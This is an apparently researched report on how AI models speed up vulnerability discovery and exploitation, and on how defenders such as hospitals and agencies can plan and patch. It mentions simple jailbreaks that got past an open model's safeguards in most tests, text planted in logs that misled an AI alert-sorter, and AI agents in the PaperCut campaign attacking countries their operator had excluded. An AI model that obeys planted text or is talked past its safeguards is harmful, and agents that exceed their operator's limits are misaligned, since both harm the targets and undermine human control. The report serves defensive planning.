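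The most dramatic figure comes from a project called Zero Day Clock. *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) reports that the project's mean time from disclosure to attack fell from 21.5 days in 2025 to −8 hours in July 2026. The project separately reports that more than 80% of the flaws were zero-days. Geenens, who works for the security vendor Radware, also takes the negative mean as a sign that most were zero-days, but a few very early attacks can make a mean negative, as in the example with one early attack in ten.

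The latest year's average also looks too low, just as the most recent lags look too short, because the slow cases haven't been counted yet. Suppose attackers exploit eight of ten flaws one day before the notice and the other two 150 days after it. The final mean is 29.2 days, but a mean taken three months after the notices would include only the first eight and come to −1 day. Lbath and colleagues avoided this error by requiring at least 104 days of follow-up for every record.

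There is therefore no good evidence that AI has made the first attack come sooner. But the steady record is not reassuring, because the median time to exploit was already 2 to 5 days, and users take weeks to install a fix. These measures also cover only the small share of flaws that attackers use. AI could do harm by raising that share, or the number of victims per flaw, without changing the time to exploit.

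### Exploits built from published fixes

Turning a published fix into an exploit used to take experts weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry malware spread 59 days after Microsoft's fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. In June 2026, Xiao and Abbott's team at Anthropic reported how long AI models need to turn a fix into an exploit.

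The experiment began with 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web-page code. Mozilla makes such fixes public in its source code before it ships them to users, and for these 18 the median gap was 19 days. Each model received a fix and the versions of the program from before and after it, with no internet access. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight, all in about 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour, and Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for that fix. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and two older models built one each.

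Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The team chose 21 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview triggered 18 and turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. No other model produced such an exploit. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

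These tests made the attacker's job easier. The team switched off the safeguards on its public models and gave each model the relevant fix. The Firefox tests ran on one component instead of the whole browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection.

An independent experiment removed some of these advantages. Epoch AI gave the open-weight GLM 5.3 the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything public on the day of that version's release. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these early fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones repaired security flaws. It had one initial instruction and no further help.

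GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In each case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,000 of computation per version. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

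The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so the six successes are not independent. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on Chrome without success. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a smaller version of GLM 5.3 built an exploit from two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40. Starting from known flaws is much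 easier than defeating the current version of the browser.

Epoch AI presented its task to GLM 5.3 as a security exercise and met no refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, but that may not be fast enough. If fixes became public at random times during the week and all shipped at the end of it, an attacker who needed 48 hours to build an exploit would have one before release for about 71% of the fixes. An attacker who needed 12 hours would have one for about 93%. After release, users would still have to restart their browsers to get the fixes.

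### The PaperCut campaign

In late August 2026, the maker of PaperCut, a print-management program, released emergency fixes for two flaws and confirmed that attackers were already using them. The Russian magazine Хакер (2026) describes both flaws as zero-days. Eurasia Review reports that another attacker began building exploits for the same flaws four days after the advisory.

That attacker, who probably spoke Russian, used a DeepSeek model through OpenAI's Codex software. Хакер reports that AI helped compare the fixed and unfixed versions of the program. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) relays the security firm GreyNoise's finding that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim, on 31 August, in under four hours. Once the campaign was running, its agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise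 counted at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries, and 204 of the 395 victims were in education.

Both the attacker and the defenders still affected the outcome. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* notes that the attacker set the goals and decided what to do with each break-in, and that nothing further happened at several victims for days because the attacker gave no instructions. The agents also attacked organisations in countries the attacker had told them to avoid. At least one target's web firewall blocked an attempt.

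Anyone who installed the fix within four days was safe from this campaign, unless an earlier attacker had already got in. At the patching speeds above, 90% or more of machines would still have been vulnerable. The campaign also wouldn't change any time-to-exploit figure, because those figures record only the first attack on each flaw and somebody else had attacked first. Most of the known victims here came from a later attack.

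### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, unfinished work piles up. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this as a queue. The inputs are the number of undiscovered flaws in an organisation's systems (U), the share that people would find each month without AI (f), the factor by which AI speeds up the search (k), and the share of finds that need action (θ). Faghani breaks f down further into search effort, the size of the exposed surface and the quality of coverage. Each month,

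a = θ × k × f × U

repairs join the queue, and staff can complete μ of them. The queue stays under control only if a is smaller than μ. The critical speed-up is therefore k = μ / (θ × f × U).

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 undiscovered flaws and finds 2% of them a month. If half of those it finds need repair, its staff have 10 repairs to do each month and can do 25. The critical speed-up, above which repairs start to pile up, is therefore 2.5. If AI made searching four times as fast, 40 repairs would arrive in the first month and 15 of them would have to wait.

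The queue doesn't grow by 15 a month forever, because a faster search uses up the undiscovered flaws. New code keeps adding more, which Faghani's model includes. If the organisation adds 20 flaws a month, the same number that it used to find, the queue develops like this:

| AI speed-up (k) | Staff can do 25 repairs a month | Staff can do 50 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No queue | No queue |
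| 4 | Peaks at about 57 after 9 months, clears after 20 | No queue |
| 10 | Peaks at about 240 after 9 months, clears after 30 | Peaks at about 88 after 4 months, clears after 10 |

In the long run, the number of repairs needed each month depends on how fast new flaws enter the code, so in this example it settles back to 10 however fast AI finds them. If the organisation added 60 flaws a month, 30 would need repair, and a staff that could repair only 25 would never catch up.

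Overload also makes people worse at choosing what to repair first. Faghani models the quality of this sorting as 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1)) when L, the number of arrivals divided by the number staff can assess, is above 1. The parameter γ sets how strongly overload reduces quality. If γ = 1 and there are twice as many arrivals as staff can assess, quality halves and the modeled exposure from each waiting flaw doubles. Nobody has measured γ, so the direction of this effect is more believable than its size.

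Attackers' speed matters separately, because a flaw is dangerous for the time it takes to repair minus the time it takes to build an exploit. If the repair takes 60 days and the exploit takes 30, the flaw is dangerous for 30 days. An attacker who works ten times as fast builds the exploit in 3 days, which extends the danger to 57 days even if they find no new flaws.

Faghani then simulates break-ins spreading through 260 connected systems, with AI finding flaws eight times as fast. One remedy doubles the number of repairs, and another weakens the connections between systems by 60% to make it harder for an intruder to move around. Faghani writes in the abstract that the second can work better than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs. But in the paper's results for such a network, doubling repairs works better, with a final risk score of 0.66, compared with 0.83 for weaker connections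 and 0.62 for both remedies together. The inputs are assumptions, not measurements from real organisations, so the scores are not forecasts.

The model may explain why the median time to fix barely moved between January and October 2026 while monthly CVE records nearly quadrupled. The median counts only completed repairs, so it could stay steady even as the queue of unfixed vulnerabilities grows. Maintainers fix only a small share of bulk reports, which suggests that this is happening in at least some projects.

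AI may also raise μ. Lbath and colleagues find that by October 2025 agents were writing correct fixes without supervision. OpenAI reports that partners had to undo 0.53% of the fixes from its automated repair system, Defense Factory. But the evidence that AI can repair flaws is weaker than the evidence that it can find them, and on one benchmark a model working alone introduced new flaws.

### What a warning of one, six or twelve months would allow

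The table shows what share of machines would have the fix for a given flaw by the time attackers get a strong exploit-finding model. It assumes that defenders have advance warning, find the flaw on the first day of it, and that machines update at the speeds above. The slow software maker takes 119 days to produce the fix, the highest yearly median at the Zero Day Initiative. The fast one takes 26 days, as Chrome did with AI-credited reports.

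| Warning | Slow maker, manual updates | Slow maker, silent updates | Fast maker, manual updates | Fast maker, silent updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0% | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| 6 months | 66% | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| 12 months | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A month is too short to develop and distribute many new fixes. It is more useful for installing existing ones, which would reach about 40% of the remaining unpatched machines with manual updates and 54% with silent updates. Attackers can learn about a flaw by studying its fix, so machines that haven't installed it are probably the most urgent.

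Six months is enough to patch most machines if the flaw is typical and somebody fixes it promptly. But half of all fixes take longer than the median, and many bulk reports never lead to a fix. The organisation in the queue example, with AI searching four times as fast, would still have about 50 repairs waiting after six months and about as many after twelve.

Twelve months would be long enough to patch nearly all machines that can update. However, the table overstates how many machines end up patched, because its constant rate ignores those whose owners rarely or never update them. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have fixed maintenance windows or software that only the vendor may change. A longer warning helps little with devices that will not get an update.

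The lag shortens all of these warnings. Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview 185 days before anyone could download GLM 5.3, and the model was announced 42 days after staff got it. If a software maker was slow to issue fixes but its updates installed silently, a flaw found on the day staff got the model would have been closed on about 82% of machines by the time GLM 5.3 was available. A flaw found on the day of the announcement would have been closed on 46%. Partners who had the model early did better than that, and everyone else had to wait for the announcement.

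Epoch AI found that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months. At the current pace, defenders can therefore expect at most that much warning, even if a developer announces a new exploit-finding ability immediately. A twelve-month warning would require open models to fall further behind.

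## Security planning when the attacker's ability is unknown

Defenders can expect a few months of warning at best, and none if whoever has the ability keeps it secret. A hospital or water company therefore has to choose its protections before anyone can show that an attacker has an exploit-finding AI. A rough probability that an attacker has one is enough for a sensible choice.

### A rule for deciding without proof

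A protection is worth buying if the probability of an attack (p), multiplied by the loss that the protection would avoid (D), exceeds its cost (C):

p × D > C

Suppose a hospital's office computers, patient records and scanners share one network. A criminal who broke into any of them could shut down the rest, which would cost the hospital $20 million in cancelled treatment and rebuilding. For $500,000, the hospital could divide the network into compartments with a few guarded connections between them, which would limit the loss to $8 million. This would save $12 million in a break-in, so it is worth the cost if the chance of one is above 0.5 / 12, or about 4.2%. If the compartments last five years, that is less than 1% a year.

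The hospital could also wait for public evidence of AI attacks and build the compartments then. Waiting saves the $500,000 if the attacks never come. If they do come, the hospital pays anyway and is exposed while the work goes on. Let q be the chance that attackers with exploit-finding AI will turn to hospitals like this one, r the monthly chance of a break-in once they do, and g the number of extra months the hospital spends unprotected because it waited. Acting now is the cheaper choice if

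q > C / (C + r × g × D)

Suppose the work takes nine months and r is 1%. Under the table's assumption that the attacks are at least nine months away, a hospital that starts today finishes in time.

| Warning | Months unprotected after waiting (g) | Act now if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence comes 9 months or more before the attacks | 0 | Never; waiting is cheaper |
| 6 months before | 3 | 58% |
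| 1 month before | 8 | 34% |
| On the day the attacks begin | 9 | 32% |
| 6 months after the attacks begin | 15 | 22% |

Waiting for a warning is safe only if it comes early enough to finish the work. If the project took 18 months, a six-month warning would leave the hospital unprotected for a year, and the threshold would fall from 58% to 26%. A measure that takes a week to install can nearly always wait for a warning.

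If attackers have already started, the hospital can no longer avoid the nine months of building, so starting today only avoids the delay of waiting. If evidence is still six months away, the threshold is 41%.

The hospital has to guess q, and the absence of visible attacks helps only a little. By the earlier rough estimate for one quiet attacker, a year without visible attacks lowers a 50% probability to 43%. If the hospital uses 43% as q, it should act now if it expects one month's warning and wait if it expects six. The guess about r matters as much. If r is 0.2% a month instead of 1%, the 34% threshold rises to 72%.

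The risk from ordinary crime can be enough to justify the compartments, without any guess about attackers' AI capabilities. If criminals using known methods have a 0.3% chance of a serious break-in each month, the compartments avoid an expected loss of $36,000 a month and pay for themselves in about 14 months.

### Which measures need a warning

Compartments limit the damage even from a flaw that nobody has reported, so their value doesn't depend on how long the lag is. An emergency patch is useless until the software's maker knows of the flaw and has fixed it. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed protections. They rated it strong if more than a vendor's word confirmed that the protection had improved security in large-scale use, moderate if someone other than a vendor had measured any result on real software, and weak otherwise.

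| Measure | Needs a warning? | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe code | No | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Less exposed software | No | Moderate | Cutting unneeded parts out of an operating system's core removed 50% to 85% of what attackers could reach |
| Automatic updates | No | Moderate | Half of vulnerable machines had the fix two weeks sooner than with manual updates |
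| Compartments | No | Moderate | Reports of one kind of Chrome flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months once the browser kept websites apart |
| Rehearsed recovery | No | Not graded | |
| Emergency patching | Yes | Not graded | |
| Temporary disconnection | Yes | Not graded | |

Memory-safe programming languages prevent a whole class of flaws by stopping a program from reading or writing memory that it should not touch. Their strong grade applies to new code. Lbath and colleagues say that AI has so far translated only programs of a few thousand lines from C, an older language, into a memory-safe one. A hospital can't rewrite its software, but it can prefer suppliers who use memory-safe languages.

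Automatic updates can also break software. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, automated security updates to third-party components broke the build of the program using them 3% of the time. That risk is worth taking for an office computer, but it may not be for a ventilator, and the rule should then count the harm from a bad update as part of C.

Eight of the 15 protections got a weak grade, including most of those that use language models. One vendor reports that 80% of its AI system's intruder alerts were correct over 120 days. But in a separate test, an AI that sorted alerts missed at least 40.4% of the real attacks in one scenario. In another scenario, text planted in the logs misled the model.

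Nobody has tested any of the 15 against an attacker who uses AI, and a protection's record against people may overstate its value. Suppose an intruder has to pass three independent barriers and has a 20% chance at each, which gives a 0.8% chance of passing all three. If AI raised the chance at each barrier to 60%, the chance of passing all three would be 21.6%, or 27 times as high. Layers would still be better than a single barrier, but by less than past experience suggests.

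Disconnection needs the most specific warning because it is expensive. If cutting its outside connections cost the hospital $100,000 a day, a month would cost $3 million. To justify that, the chance of a $20 million break-in that month would have to be above 15%. A general report that AI systems have become better at finding flaws would rarely raise the chance that high, but news of attacks on other hospitals through software this hospital also uses might.

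Preparing to disconnect is much cheaper and needs no warning. In May 2026, CISA began a programme called CI Fortify to help operators of essential services do this. According to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026), operators should document their systems, back up important files and practise replacing equipment or working by hand. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months". CISA designed the programme for conflicts between states, not for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* explains that the planning assumes attackers are already inside the network, so it also suits a long lag.

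### What governments now ask for

CISA set the strictest deadlines. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) announced on 10 June, orders US federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. The announcement gives AI as one reason, since it may shorten the time between a fix and the first attack. The deadline depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine from the internet?
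- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

If the answers all point to the greater danger, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Less dangerous combinations of answers allow two weeks or two months, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the machine's next major upgrade. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines.

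Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the recommended response to the worst cases. Within two hours of CISA listing a flaw, an agency should work out whether the three-day rule applies. Within a day it should save the evidence that would be lost when a machine is switched off, and then install the fix. By the end of the third day it should have a written report on whether anyone broke in.

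Few flaws should need this treatment. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day rule and 60% could wait for an upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

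The directive speeds up the response to known danger but does little during the lag. The three-day deadline can't start until CISA has evidence of an attack, and *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a legal analysis, notes that it also assumes a fix or workaround exists. The other three questions are more useful during the lag because an agency can answer them before anyone has seen an attack. Taking a machine off the internet can also change its deadline, which gives agencies a reason to expose less software, and that helps against flaws nobody has reported.

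The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires software makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, starting on 11 September 2026. This could shorten the time between the discovery of an attack and a public warning, but like the three-day rule, it applies only after somebody has noticed the attack.

Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC advises starting with internet-facing equipment and working inwards. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the NCSC wants updates installed by default except on safety-critical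 systems, and says that patching alone will not be enough. It also recommends memory-safe software, and hardware that limits the damage from an error.

Several governments have asked organisations to prepare without claiming to have seen attacks. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* says there are no signs yet of anyone misusing these abilities but tells companies to plan ahead. New Zealand issued advice for senior leaders in April, and in June NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) told network defenders that effective security controls remain the best defence.

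Australia's signals agency, ASD, went further, judging it "no longer safe" to assume attackers will trail the best models by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. ASD argued partly that cheap open models could reproduce many of Mythos Preview's finds. This was weak support, because in the best-known tests of those models, the testers had shown them where to look. GLM 5.3's results later gave the warning a firmer basis.

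### Signs that attackers may be catching up

An independent evaluation is the clearest sign that AI systems have gained exploit-finding ability. It can cause a false alarm because a simulated network without active defenders is easier to attack than a real one. More often, it comes too late or understates the ability, because AISI can test only the models it has access to, its budgets are smaller than a determined attacker's, and public evaluations don't cover secret programmes.

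A sudden rise in one company's fixes may mean that its staff have a new tool, as it probably did at firms that had Mythos Preview before its announcement on 7 April 2026. The company may also have hired more researchers, raised its rewards or published a backlog all at once. A rise across a group of companies is therefore better evidence than a rise at one. Lbath and colleagues found that vulnerability records issued by software makers for their own products rose 2.8 times in the first ten months of 2026, after growing by at most 1.3 times a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times.

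The age of reported flaws may be a better sign of new exploit-finding ability than their number. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month as in 2025. When many flaws surface together after surviving a decade of inspection, it suggests that somebody is searching in a new way. But Lbath and colleagues know the age of only 2% to 3% of flaws outside the Linux kernel. The reports also come from defenders, so they show that the ability exists, but attackers may have gained it earlier, later or not at all.

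An open-weight model's release date is definite, but its strength is less certain because the developer may have trained it on exercises much like the published tests. The US government's assessment of GLM 5.3 appeared in September, after the model's August release, so defenders who waited for it lost some of the time they had to prepare. A weak open model is also little reassurance, since some attackers use stolen accounts to reach stronger hosted models.

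These signs can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose the hospital puts q at 30%, and then sees a sign that would appear 80% of the time if attackers were about to gain the ability and 30% of the time if they were not. Its estimate rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3), or 53%. With one month's warning, this moves the estimate from just below the 34% threshold to well above it. A second sign would add less than it seemed to if both came from the same model. For example, a good test result for Mythos Preview and a jump in Microsoft's fixes could have the same cause.

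The hospital should decide beforehand how it will respond to each sign. It might patch weekly instead of monthly after an open-weight release, and disconnect after confirmed attacks on similar hospitals. Without such a plan, it will spend the first days of a short warning period arguing about what the warning means.

### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Much of this advice assumes a security team. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. It cites a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

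Spending little on security was often reasonable because attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce and had better targets. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of getting $20,000 out of a small clinic, an expected gain of $2,000. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of skilled work, the clinic isn't worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the clinic becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone expect many such organisations to invest only after an attack has done them serious damage.

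The decision rule can also mislead a small organisation that counts only its own losses. If the invented hospital bore $4 million of the $12 million loss and its patients bore the rest, counting only the hospital's share would raise the threshold for acting with one month's warning from 34% to 61%. This gap supports public funding or legal requirements, since patients can't buy the compartments themselves.

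Old equipment is the hardest part of this planning. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them, and he notes that many connected devices have no team to update them. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes Paul Chichester of the NCSC making the same point about organisations generally: "We can't patch everything." Lbath and colleagues gave isolating such machines a weak grade because nobody has measured the effect, but it is sound in principle, since an attacker can't use a flaw in a machine that no connection reaches.

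A small organisation can start with an inventory of its systems. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* puts this first, because nobody can patch a machine they don't know they have, and then tells organisations to prioritise internet-facing systems and the programs the business can't do without. Unplugging unused equipment and turning on automatic updates cost little and need no specialist afterwards. Renting software from a large provider also hands over much of the patching, but makes the organisation dependent on that provider.

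CISA encourages states, local governments and operators of essential services to follow its directive voluntarily, AFCEA reports. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed the directive on to its members. A utility with two technicians cannot follow an hour-by-hour plan overnight, but it could still use the four questions to identify the few fixes that can't wait until Monday.

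### Whether defenders are preparing for the wrong fight

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Jiwon Lim's essay for the US think tank CSIS, argues that defenders who fixate on AI-found zero-days risk "preparing for the wrong fight". Lim's evidence is that in 2025, 82% of the intrusions that the security company CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software, and weak logins or stolen identities played a part in almost 90% of the cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated. AI mostly makes familiar methods faster and cheaper. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers, but still directed every stage.

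Part of this is already out of date. Lim wrote that the gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and what attackers use was still large "for now", when access to Mythos Preview was restricted. GLM 5.3 came out in August, and by then Google had reported a criminal zero-day that AI had probably helped find. Plans also have to allow for AI improving during the work. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, the hacking tasks that AI can reliably complete would become about 3.8 times as long during the hospital's nine-month project.

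The two sides differ less over what to buy than over what to buy first. Lim assumes that any single control will fail, and so recommends dividing networks, limiting what each account can do and keeping good logs, all of which also help against AI-found zero-days. Lim is right about the order for most organisations. Suppose two-factor login would cost the invented hospital $100,000 and halve its 0.3% monthly chance of an ordinary break-in. In the first year it would avoid an expected $360,000 of losses, or $3.60 for each dollar spent, whereas the compartments would avoid $432,000, or 86 cents for each dollar. The hospital should fix its logins first. The compartments would then avoid only $216,000 a year in losses from ordinary crime and take more than two years to pay for themselves from those savings alone, so the hospital's guess about AI attackers would again affect whether they are worth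 buying.

Lim's objection applies least to operators that already have strong logins and that a foreign state might want to attack, such as power companies, because much of their remaining risk comes from flaws that nobody has reported.
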